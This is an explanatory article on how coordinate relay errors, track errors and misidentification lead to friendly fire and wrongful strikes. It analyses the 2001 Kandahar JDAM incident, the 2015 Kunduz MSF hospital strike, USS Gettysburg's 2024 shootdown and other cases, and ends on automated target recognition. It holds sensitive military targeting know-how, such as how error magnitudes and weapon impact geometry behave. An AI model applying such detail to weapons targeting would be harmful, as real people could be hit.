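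Each second in the original adds about 12 metres to this error, up to 729 metres for 59 seconds. The result never looks odd, because every number from 00 to 59 is also a valid decimal. The opposite mistake is sometimes easier to notice, since a decimal part of .83 can't be 83 seconds. If the listener reads the same digits as decimal degrees, 34.1550°, the point moves 12 kilometres, and an alert crew may wonder why the target is so far from the fighting. An error of a few hundred metres is more dangerous because it can move the point to a different building without seeming absurd.

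The map datum can change too. A datum is a model of the Earth's shape and position from which surveyors measure latitude and longitude. GPS uses WGS 84, but many older maps use other datums, in which the same digits refer to a different place on the ground. Near Tokyo, the old Japanese datum and WGS 84 differ by around 450 metres. Comparing the digits at both ends of a radio call will not reveal this error, because the digits are identical.

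American ground forces usually give positions in the Military Grid Reference System, which divides the world into lettered squares 100 kilometres wide. The digits after the letters give the distance east and north from the square's southwest corner. Four digits in each direction identify a 10-metre square, and three identify a 100-metre square. If a clerk drops the last digit of each number, the reference is less precise but still correct. It becomes wrong if someone later replaces the missing digits with zeros and the software treats the corner of the 100-metre square as the target's position. The target could be anywhere in that square, on average 77 metres from the corner and at most 141.

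Listeners also swap digits. In a 10-metre grid, writing 4271 as 4721 adds 450 units and moves the point 4.5 kilometres, while writing it as 4217 moves the point 540 metres. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes a number by nine times the difference between them, multiplied by the place value of the right-hand digit. If the last two digits differ by only one, swapping them moves the point 90 metres, perhaps to a house across the street. A check that adds up the digits would miss all of these swaps because the sum stays the same.

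A guided bomb also needs the target's elevation, because it comes down at an angle. If the elevation is wrong by h and the bomb meets level ground at an angle θ, it misses by h divided by the tangent of θ. With an elevation 30 metres too high, it lands about 17 metres beyond the target at an impact angle of 60 degrees, and 52 metres beyond it at 30 degrees. If someone enters 500 metres as 500 feet, the elevation is 348 metres too low, and at 60 degrees the bomb falls about 200 metres short. Even with the right unit, a target's height above sea level can differ by up to about 100 metres from its height above the smooth model of the Earth that GPS uses.

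People can disagree about what coordinates refer to even when every digit has been passed on correctly. The coordinates may mark a compound's gate, its centre, one roof inside it, or even the position of the person reading them out.

### Target location error

Before a strike nobody knows how far a particular target's stated position is from the true one, or they would correct it. Staff instead estimate a radius within which the true position should lie 90% of the time, and American doctrine sorts these radii into six categories:

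| Category | Horizontal error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 6 m |
| 2 | 7 to 15 m |
| 3 | 16 to 30 m |
| 4 | 31 to 91 m |
| 5 | 92 to 305 m |
| 6 | More than 305 m |

The limits look odd in metres because they are round numbers of feet. Much of the error comes from the first measurement. For the soldier on the hill, a compass error of one degree shifts the measured position of a house two kilometres away by 35 metres, which is enough to put it in category 4.

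Makers of sensors and weapons often state accuracy as a circular error probable, the radius that contains half of all results, whereas the categories are based on the 90% radius. When errors scatter evenly in every direction, the 90% radius is 1.82 times the circular error probable. A sensor with a circular error probable of 10 metres therefore has a 90% radius of about 18 metres and belongs in category 3, but a reader who overlooks the percentage will put it in category 2.

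A more accurate bomb does little to make up for wrong coordinates. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that steers it to a set of coordinates, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* reported that it should land within 13 metres of them. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so with a 30-metre error in the target's location, the total error is about 33 metres. A bomb that hit its coordinates exactly would only reduce the total to 30 metres.

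These categories describe properly made measurements. *Navigational Errors* separately treats mistakes such as misreading an instrument or taking the wrong value from a table. A category 1 coordinate with two swapped digits is still labelled "category 1", although it may now be kilometres from the target.

### What read-back and digital transfer catch

Read-back is the usual protection against relay errors. The receiver repeats the coordinates, and the sender compares them with the original. Procedures differ on what the receiver must repeat. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Close Air Support* reproduces a NATO briefing form that requires the controller to state the target's elevation but does not require the crew to read it back. The revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3* that replaced the 1995 edition requires crews to read back elevation, target location and restrictions,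 by voice or digitally.

How much this helps depends on how many errors occur and how many the sender notices. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four handovers introduces an error 1% of the time. The share of messages that arrive wrong is 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%. If read-back catches 80% of errors, the rate at each handover falls to 0.2%, and 1 − 0.998^4, or 0.8%, arrive wrong. But the first measurement may also be wrong. The table gives the number of wrong coordinates in every 1,000 that reach the weapon:

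| | No read-back | Read-back catches 80% of relay errors | Read-back catches all relay errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number always right at the start | 39 | 8 | 0 |
| Number wrong at the start 1% of the time | 49 | 18 | 10 |

In the bottom row, more than half of the errors that get past an 80% read-back existed before the first transmission. These rates are assumptions. Armed forces publish few measurements of relay errors, if any, and the true rates must vary with fatigue, training and radio quality. The formula also treats the handovers as independent, but in practice errors probably cluster when a tired crew is listening to a broken signal.

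A digital link prevents mishearing and mistyping, and it can use error-detecting codes to reject messages damaged by noise. It can also convert formats and datums automatically if someone has labelled the original correctly. If the label is wrong, every machine down the line will make the same wrong conversion. Read-back and digital transfer both confirm that the number arrived intact, but not that it was correct when sent.

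The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-09.3* requires somebody to compare the coordinates with the target, a step it calls correlation, in every close air support attack, meaning an air attack near friendly troops. The joint terminal attack controller, who directs the aircraft on behalf of the ground commander, must confirm that the crew has acquired the correct target or a mark that indicates it. In a "bomb on target" attack the crew has to find the target, but in a "bomb on coordinate" attack it does not. Fighter Sweep, a site on combat aviation, explains that in a "bomb on coordinate" attack the crew enters precise coordinates directly into the aircraft's system, which is useful when cloud hides the ground. In a "bomb on target" attack the coordinates are usually rough, and the controller guides the crew to the target by describing it.

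A bombing crew may rely on coordinates or mostly on a description of the target, and each method failed in one of two attacks in Afghanistan.

### The battery change, December 2001

On 5 December 2001, a B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM among American and allied Afghan soldiers north of Kandahar. The bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers and five Afghan fighters, according to *Defense Department Report, December 5*. Hamid Karzai, soon to become Afghanistan's interim leader, was with them and survived.

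Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from defence officials who spoke to the press afterwards. Backspace's *Friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002), a blog post that quotes one such report, says an Air Force controller was calculating the coordinates of a Taliban outpost with a Precision Lightweight GPS Receiver when he changed its battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position, as its makers had programmed it to do. The controller didn't realise this and passed that position to the bomber.

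The accounts disagree on details. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* describes him as a member of a tactical air control party, a less experienced kind of specialist than a combat controller, and says he radioed in the coordinates. Time's *The curse of friendly fire* says the receiver itself transmitted the aim point. The Pentagon's first report put the explosion about 100 metres from friendly troops, but the later report that Backspace quotes says the bomb landed on their command post. The later version fits the explanation better, because a JDAM aimed at the receiver should have landed much closer than that.

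StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) reports, without clear sourcing, that minutes earlier the controller had calculated the same target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy F-18s, then recalculated it in decimal degrees for the B-52. If so, he would have expected the digits to look different, and a sudden change in the display would have given him less reason for suspicion.

Read-back could not have caught the error, because any coordinates the crew read back would have matched the controller's screen, which showed his own position. A digital link would have delivered the same coordinates faster. By the measure of target location error, they were probably very accurate, since a satellite receiver can determine its own position much better than a soldier can estimate that of a distant ridge, but they gave the controller's location instead of the target's.

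Comparing the target coordinates with the position of friendly forces would have exposed the error. The NATO briefing form has entries for both, and the crew must read both back. If the two entries give the same place, somebody has made a mistake, however good the radio link. According to StrategyPage, the Pentagon concluded that troops needed more training with their equipment. That was reasonable, but a trained soldier changing a battery under fire may still forget what the receiver does next. If the display had stated whose position it showed, he would have had less to remember.

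### Kunduz, October 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship, a transport aircraft converted to carry heavy guns, destroyed the main building of a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2015) counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the number of dead to 42, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The investigators belonged to the armed forces that had carried out the attack, and many technical details are blacked out in the released version. But the investigators had the gunship's video and recorded radio traffic, so the sequence of messages is well established.

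The intended target was a building of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence service. Afghan special forces believed the Taliban held it and planned to clear it that night. The Afghan forces gave the correct coordinates to the commander of the American ground force, who was in the police headquarters about 500 metres away. His controller radioed them to the gunship, and the navigator read them back correctly.

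When the crew pointed a camera at the coordinates, they saw an open field 329 metres west of the NDS building. The official account, quoted by KPBS (2016), attributes this to the aircraft's distance. According to Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF hospital a tragic but avoidable accident, Pentagon finds* (2015), the crew thought someone had fired a missile at them, so they had withdrawn to an orbit eight miles out, far enough to make their targeting less accurate. At that range, a pointing error of about one and a half degrees across the line of sight would move the view by 329 metres.

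The camera operator looked for something more like the target and found a large walled compound about 300 metres from the false point in the field. The compound was the hospital, which was slightly nearer to that point than the NDS building was. The fire control officer moved the target position in the aircraft's system to the compound, because it was "most likely what it is". From then on the guns were following the compound, while the ground force had the coordinates of a different position.

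The navigator told the controller that the coordinates led to a field and that there was a large complex 300 metres to the southwest, and asked whether this was the target. The controller consulted the ground commander, who consulted the Afghans, and about 15 seconds later the controller said it was. None of the Americans on the ground could see either compound. Direction could not distinguish the two, because they lay at bearings of 211 and 222 degrees from the police headquarters. The navigator never gave the coordinates of the complex he had described. If he had, the controller could have compared two sets of coordinates about 400 metres apart.

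The crew came close to finding the mistake when the gunship moved back over the city and its sensors became more accurate. The operator re-entered the original coordinates, and the camera now pointed at the NDS building. He told the others he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot did not respond. In the radio exchange that followed, someone, apparently the controller, expressed "great confidence in the grids passed", which were correct. But the navigator told him that the grids led to an open field, which had been true only from the distant orbit, and did not mention the second compound.

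The crew asked for a better description instead. The description came from the Afghans through an interpreter, the ground commander and the controller, about as many people as a coordinate passes through, and it had no digits to check. It was of an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, which, as U.S. Forces-Afghanistan observed, would fit much of an Afghan town. The crew asked which side the gate was on, and the controller said north. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the only vehicle gate the crew could see at the NDS building was on the south. The one specific detail in the description was therefore wrong for the intended target and happened to fit the hospital. A crew member wrote afterwards that it had made them certain.

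Just before firing, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was the T-shaped building in the centre of the compound. The crew had been looking at that building for an hour. The controller again agreed without being able to see it. The investigators criticised the navigator's communication as "leading", and this question was an example. It contained its own answer, and the controller had little basis for disagreeing without seeing the building.

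Perfect coordinates would have saved the hospital, but the crew would then have attacked the NDS building, which would also have broken the rules of engagement. The crew had seen no hostile act at either compound, and the investigators found that the ground commander's authorisation broke those rules.

### The headquarters that had the number

The hospital had been in the American no-strike database since October 2014, but the crew did not have it. They had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack, without the usual briefing or a chart of protected sites. An officer at their headquarters emailed them updated material, including the hospital's location, at 18:47. The aircraft's data link failed at 21:09, before the email reached the crew. The failure also cut off the video that commanders would normally have used to follow the flight. According to its time stamp, the email arrived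 on the afternoon of 4 October, the day after the strike. Nobody at the headquarters checked that the crew had received it or tried to pass the location by radio.

Several headquarters had the hospital's coordinates. MSF sent them again on 29 September, and at least 35 people received them by email before the strike. The Washington Times (2016) quotes an operations centre officer who remembered seeing them on a piece of paper at least two days before the strike. The official plan for retaking Kunduz left out the no-strike list, although it was available to the planners. The database listed the site under the name "Kondoz Hospital (Kondoz) Spinzar", so a search for MSF's name might have missed it, but comparing coordinates would have found it.

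That comparison required knowing where the gunship was aiming, and between 01:00 and 02:07 only its crew knew. At 02:07 the electronic warfare officer radioed the target's coordinates to the headquarters that controlled the aircraft. He used the wrong radio procedure, and the recording is garbled. Nobody acknowledged the message, read it back or plotted the position, and the first round hit at 02:08.

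General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said that the headquarters knew the hospital's coordinates and had the no-strike list but did not realise that the target matched an entry on it. The Washington Times (2015) concluded that an operator who compared the coordinates could have prevented the deaths. To prevent all the deaths, someone would have had to plot the position in the 02:07 message, recognise it and reach the crew within a minute. But the gunship went on firing for 30 minutes, or about an hour by MSF's account, so even a slow comparison could have saved lives.

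MSF telephoned the special operations task force for help at 02:19. The task force's operations centre had believed that the Afghans were heading for a different NDS site, a prison in the south of the city, and had sent a drone to watch it. Officers now asked for and got the coordinates the gunship's crew were firing at. Two minutes later the officers asked whether the gunship had hit a large compound further south, which they took to be the hospital. The crew answered, accurately, that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building. The staff did not match the two sets of coordinates until an officer had telephoned MSF again to confirm the hospital's position. At 02:33 he told the operations centre, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." The crew stopped firing about five minutes later.

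## How a shared operating picture is built and how it fails

A shared operating picture is supposed to show friendly, hostile, civilian and unknown objects on one display. It should combine the kind of information that was separated at Kunduz, where several headquarters had the hospital's coordinates but, for an hour, only the gunship's crew knew where its guns were pointing. Air defence relies on such pictures more than most kinds of warfare do, because aircraft move too fast for crews to exchange every position by voice.

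In a warship's combat information centre, the room from which officers direct its weapons, sailors see a symbol for each track. To produce a track, sensors must detect an object, software must match their reports, a person or program must assign the object an identity, and a network must pass the result to other units.

### From radar echo to symbol

A radar report consists of a position and a time. It does not show whether the object is the one the radar detected ten seconds earlier. To work that out, software predicts where each tracked object should be and draws a zone, called a gate, around the prediction. Suppose a jet flies at 250 metres per second and the radar scans it every ten seconds. The next echo should come from about 2,500 metres further along. If the prediction is typically off by 300 metres and the radar by 400, the combined error is 500 metres, and a gate with a radius of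 three times that error extends 1,500 metres from the predicted point.

An echo inside the gate updates the track. If no echo arrives, the software moves the symbol along the predicted path for a while and then deletes it. An echo outside every gate starts a new track. When two jets fly 1,000 metres apart, each echo can fall inside both gates. The software then usually picks the pairing with the smallest total distance between echoes and predictions, which is a good guess but can be wrong. With smaller gates, the software would confuse the two jets less often, but it would lose a jet that turned hard.

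Operators also have to identify each track. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, a transponder that replies to a coded radio signal. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly jet's transponder may be broken, or the ship's own equipment may be failing to send the signal or display the reply. Operators also consider flight plans, speed, height and where the object came from. American systems then label the track as pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect or hostile.

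Link 16 is the usual way to distribute tracks. Stevens's *Single Integrated Air Picture* describes it as the primary network that all the US services use for this purpose. Its members take turns transmitting in very short time slots. Ships and radar aircraft send the tracks they hold, and friendly aircraft send their own position and identity in a precise participant location and identification (PPLI) message. A friendly jet therefore identifies itself through both IFF and the data link.

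When a ship receives a track from another unit, its computers have to work out whether the track is an object the ship's own radar already holds. This is the gate problem again, with extra sources of error. If a ship's radar is misaligned by half a degree, an aircraft 150 kilometres away appears 1.3 kilometres from its true position, which may put it outside the gate. Each unit does this matching on its own computers, with its own sensors and whatever data the radio has delivered, so the "common" picture is a set of separately calculated pictures that ought to agree.

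### Errors in tracks

One aircraft can appear as two when a misaligned radar or a late message puts the remote track too far from the local one for the two to be matched. The duplicate may have no IFF reply attached, so it can look like an intruder flying close to a friendly aircraft.

Two aircraft can also merge into one symbol. A hostile jet behind a friendly one may disappear from the display or share the friendly jet's label. Operators sometimes merge tracks on purpose into a single "formation" track that shows the number of aircraft, but then one wrong label applies to all of them.

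When two aircraft cross, their tracks can swap. Each symbol then carries the other aircraft's number, history and identity, but nothing on the display looks odd. An aircraft can also lose its identity without being confused with another. If the radar loses it behind a mountain and detects it again on the other side, the software may open a new track with a new number, and what operators had learned about the aircraft no longer appears with it.

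A friendly unit missing from the display is hard to notice, because an empty area looks the same whether nobody is there or nobody has reported. Differences between units' displays are even harder to notice, because each display looks orderly on its own. An officer who says "the track to the north" over the radio may not realise that the listener's display shows a different track there, or none.

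### Scoring a picture of ten aircraft

The American military services spent much of the early 2000s trying to measure such errors. They called their goal the Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP), which a requirements document described as "common, continuous, and unambiguous tracks of airborne objects of interest". The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) gave formulas for measuring these qualities.

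In an invented example, ten friendly aircraft fly for an hour near a cruiser and a carrier. The cruiser tracks nine of them throughout and never detects the tenth. At the end of the hour, its display shows 11 symbols because it has two tracks on one of the nine aircraft and a false track from sea clutter. It has correctly identified six aircraft and labelled one hostile and one unknown. The aircraft with two tracks is labelled friend on one and hostile on the other. The carrier has one correctly labelled track on each of the ten aircraft, and nine of its track numbers match the cruiser's.

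To illustrate continuity, suppose seven of the nine aircraft kept one track number on the cruiser's display for the whole hour. The eighth changed number after 30 minutes, and the ninth changed after 20 minutes and again after 40.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of real aircraft with at least one track | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |
| Clarity: ambiguity | Real tracks per tracked aircraft | 10 ÷ 9 | 1.11 |
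| Clarity: spurious tracks | Share of tracks that belong to no aircraft | 1 ÷ 11 | 9% |
| Continuity: number changes | Changes of track number per hour of tracking | 3 ÷ 9 | 0.33 |
| Continuity: longest segment | Longest time under one number, as a share of flight time | 470 ÷ 600 minutes | 78% |
| Identification completeness | Share of tracked aircraft that are not merely pending or unknown | 8 ÷ 9 | 89% |
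| Identification correctness | Share of tracked aircraft with a right label and no wrong one | 6 ÷ 9 | 67% |
| Identification ambiguity | Share of tracked aircraft with both a right and a wrong label | 1 ÷ 9 | 11% |
| Commonality | Share of all real tracks that every unit holds with the same number, position and identity | 7 ÷ 11 | 64% |

Commonality is 7 out of 11 because the two ships together hold 11 different real tracks and agree on everything for seven of them. The 11 are the nine tracks they share, the cruiser's duplicate, and the carrier's track on the aircraft that the cruiser missed. The task force also measures position accuracy as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error. If nine of the cruiser's real tracks are 100 metres off and the tenth is 2,000 metres off, the result is 640 metres, mostly because of the one bad track.

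Counting the symbols would not reveal several of these errors. Without the false track, the cruiser's display would show ten symbols for ten aircraft, although one aircraft is missing and another appears twice.

Commonality does not measure whether the agreed identity is correct. If the carrier's system accepted the cruiser's labels for the two aircraft on which they differ, commonality would rise from 64% to 82%, but the carrier's identification correctness would fall from 100% to 80%. Agreement on position can also be loose, since the task force's default setting allows height differences of up to 20,000 feet.

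Most of these measures require someone to know where the aircraft really are. Engineers can know this in a simulation or a well-instrumented exercise, though even there an uncontrolled airliner can look like a false track. In combat nobody knows the true positions, and the screen doesn't show a crew how well the picture scores. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force suggests comparing one unit's picture with another's and checking whether each is consistent over time. Both checks would miss an error that every unit shares and that doesn't change.

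### Old positions

A correct report also goes out of date while it is being sent. The distance between an object and its symbol is the object's speed multiplied by the age of the report. When the report is 20 seconds old, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) is 300 metres from its symbol, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second is 30 metres from theirs, and a jet flying at 250 metres per second is five kilometres from its symbol.

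The delays add up. If a radar takes four seconds to scan again, the ship's computer three to process the echo and the network 13 to deliver the report, the report is 20 seconds old when it arrives. A ground unit's tracker that reports only every five minutes could show that same vehicle as much as 4.5 kilometres from its true position.

Software can reduce the error by moving the symbol forward at the last known speed, provided the message carries an accurate time and the object keeps going straight. If the vehicle turns a right-angled corner just after the report and travels 300 metres, the software moves the symbol 300 metres along the old road, leaving it 424 metres from the vehicle. Without the correction, the error would have been 300 metres. Delay can also make one aircraft appear as two, because a late remote track may fail to match the local one.

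### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

At about two in the morning, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet that was coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members ejected before the missile hit. About a minute later the ship fired at another Super Hornet and narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen.

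The Navy released its 152-page investigation report on 4 December 2025. Much of it is redacted, and most of what follows comes from passages quoted by journalists. The Navy was investigating itself, but its investigators harshly criticised its officers and had access to testimony from watchstanders and aircrews.

The group was only about a week into its Red Sea operations, and Gettysburg had joined it on 18 December. The cruiser ran the group's air defence but had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser's officers took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the carrier's aircraft flew that evening. Marine Corps Times reports that the air wing's air defence briefing lacked full approval from the air and missile defence commander, and that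 not every unit received it.

Both ways a friendly jet identifies itself were unreliable. Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, and that evening it failed altogether from about six until just after nine. The outage seems to have ended more than two hours before the shooting, which Marine Corps Times places between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time, but investigators also cited a problem with the PPLI messages. The IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies, and sometimes failed to show encrypted ones or to match them with the tracks that ships shared through a separate radar network.

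Other sensors were less useful than usual. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead had radar problems. An aircraft that first appears close to a ship has no history on the display, which may have made the returning jets look more like missiles.

The Houthis answered the strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's system listed the two Super Hornets as "unknown".

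The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working, according to The War Zone, and crew members had not properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command. An intermittent fault is easy to leave out when one watch hands over to the next. Neither The War Zone nor Marine Corps Times reports what was said at the change of watch that night, so it is unclear whether knowledge of the faults was lost then or had never been shared.

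A hypothetical example illustrates how much that ignorance mattered. Suppose that over many such nights, ten friendly jets approach the ship for every cruise missile, and that a missile never answers IFF. If the equipment misses 1% of friendly replies, a silent object is a missile about 91% of the time. If it misses 30%, three of the ten jets are also silent, and a silent object is a missile only 25% of the time. The display looks the same in both cases, so a crew that wrongly believes the equipment works will treat silence as strong evidence of a missile when it is weak evidence.

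The wider group had better information than the captain did. *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) quotes investigators as writing that the group's sailors "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The sailors failed to give forceful backup, the Navy's term for speaking up and persisting when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information, and The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard.

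The strike group's lawyer seems to have been the first person on its staff to see that something was badly wrong. At 23:25 the lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". News of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the staff's watch gave no order to break off or cease fire.

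The crew of the second jet had watched the first one explode. They saw another missile rise and turn towards them, made mayday calls and switched on the afterburners. The pilot had a hand on the ejection handle when the missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. According to Task & Purpose, investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped this shot. He would have had about a minute to recognise the mistake and contact the cruiser, so the five-minute silence may explain less about the second missile than it seems to. The silence did leave a third friendly aircraft exposed, which Gettysburg had also targeted but did not fire on.

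The investigators said the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain awareness. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, but called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that the investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's systems. Business Insider reports that fatigue may also have contributed. The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025.

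The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, weak backup and poor cohesion. It is incomplete because it does not mention the equipment. Senior officers told reporters the same day that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting such faults. The equipment made the jets look suspicious, but that doesn't explain why people who could see they were friendly failed to make the cruiser's captain understand this in time.

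### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. Crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's Navy investigation examined the ship's recordings, which showed that the aircraft was climbing.

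Vincennes had first given the airliner the track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had given it 4131. The data link matched the two tracks and kept 4131. Later analysts found that 4474 then went to a distant, descending American military aircraft. They argue that the captain asked about 4474 shortly before he fired, and that anyone who looked up that number would have told him the wrong aircraft's altitude. The software had correctly removed a duplicate, but some people in the room were still using the old number.

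Fogarty's investigators recorded the change of number but attributed the false reports of a descent mainly to stress and to sailors unconsciously fitting what they saw to the attack they expected. Both explanations can be true. The investigators also considered how the crew came to associate a military IFF code with the airliner. An operator had probably left his equipment listening for replies from a spot near Bandar Abbas airport after the airliner had moved on, and picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

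When the American services set requirements for combat identification in 2001, they demanded the highest identification rate for friends, a lower one for enemies and the lowest for neutrals, because they thought neutral aircraft were probably the hardest to identify. These targets may be technically realistic, but they allow the most uncertainty for the category that includes airliners.

### An Nasiriyah, 2003

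On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two American A-10 attack aircraft repeatedly struck vehicles from Charlie Company of a US Marine battalion, north of a canal at An Nasiriyah. The air controller who cleared the attack was with another unit, Bravo Company, and could not see the vehicles. He believed that no Marines had gone further north because Bravo was supposed to be in the lead. But Bravo had been delayed going around the city, and Charlie had driven through it and crossed the canal first.

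Central Command's investigation, released in 2004, blamed a failure to coordinate the position of friendly forces. It found that the controller had cleared the pilots to attack without his checking each target. A standing order required the battalion commander's approval for this type of clearance, and the controller did not have it. Eighteen Marines died in the fighting there. Investigators attributed eight deaths to enemy fire and could not determine whether Iraqi or American weapons had killed the other ten.

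In the task force's terms this was a failure of completeness, although the picture existed mostly in radio messages and people's heads rather than on screens. Without a report from Charlie, the controller relied on knowledge of the plan. Asking the battalion where Charlie was might have been enough, if the question had got through on the overloaded radios.

### Kuwait, March 2026

Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew ejected and survived. The official US account is brief. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during a battle that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. According to Air Force Times' *3 F-15s shot down by Kuwait in friendly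 fire incident* (2026), CENTCOM also said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that an investigation was under way.

Everything more specific comes from the press. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises reports by Air & Space Forces Magazine and The Wall Street Journal, whose unnamed sources thought that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired the missiles. The Journal's sources described one aircraft and three missiles, while Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a second-hand Romanian account, cites the Journal as also reporting that Kuwaiti forces were on the highest alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar.

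The claim that a fighter jet caused the losses is now often described as an established fact, partly because a report to Congress repeated it. Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) says that in May the Congressional Research Service attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. But the service works from open sources and sees no classified assessments, so its list does not independently confirm the press reports. Financial Express' *US Iran war losses* summarises the service's 5 October update, which still called the friendly fire "apparent" and cited CENTCOM's account of Kuwaiti air defences.

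If the Journal's sources are right, the radar detected the F-15s and someone misidentified them, but the cause would still be unknown. The jets' IFF might have failed, the Kuwaitis might have been unable to read it, a data link between the two forces might have been down or absent, or a pilot might have fired despite a correct label. Each would need a different remedy, and neither government has published findings that establish which happened.

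### When pictures conflict

A display with gaps can be safer than one that looks complete. Two crews might each track nine friendly aircraft and identify six correctly. The first crew leaves the other three as unknown, while the second crew's system guesses that all three are hostile. Identification correctness is 67% for both crews, but identification completeness is 67% for the first and 100% for the second, so the worse display scores higher on completeness. The American requirement partly guards against this by also including the share of identified aircraft that are labelled correctly, which is 100% for the first crew and 67% for the second.

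A wrong label displayed as certain becomes more misleading when it is shared over the link. An officer who sees it on three ships' displays may think that three crews agree, when two of them only received it from the third. An officer who sees an "unknown" symbol at least knows what to ask about.

There is a case for filling the gaps, though, because a ship that waits for certainty may be hit. A cruise missile that appears 30 kilometres away and flies at 280 metres per second arrives in under two minutes. According to the 2001 requirements, a high proportion of unknowns would also make forces less effective. Labelling an aircraft as unknown does not protect it by itself, either. Gettysburg's system had the Super Hornets as unknown, but the crew, under attack and convinced that their own jets had landed, then treated them as missiles.

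When crews notice that their pictures differ, they can compare track numbers and positions by voice, check how old each report is, and ask which unit has the object on its own sensors and which is only repeating another unit's report. They can send another IFF query, call the aircraft on an emergency frequency or send a fighter to look at it. Forces that use data links normally appoint someone to settle conflicting identities and remove duplicate tracks. If the threat allows, the commander can order units to hold fire during these checks.

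All of this depends on somebody noticing the conflict and having the standing to interrupt. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that senior officers are obliged to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous, even though subordinate commanders have some freedom to act. A junior sailor who sees a friendly symbol where the captain sees a missile can't override anyone, and has to report the discrepancy on the right circuit, loudly enough to be heard, before the captain fires.

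## What automated target recognition gets wrong

In air defence, operators start from a radar track and work out what it is. On the ground, there are far more objects than operators, and armed forces increasingly leave the first identification to software. Automated target recognition (ATR) makes different mistakes from a person doing the same job, and some are hard to detect from the label alone.

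### From an image to a cue

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic design to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, proposed in 1993. The system used images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, even at night and through cloud. A fast first stage discarded areas that obviously contained no target. A slower second stage removed patches of natural clutter that resembled a target. The third stage classified the remaining objects by type, using features such as their outline and the arrangement of their strongest reflections.

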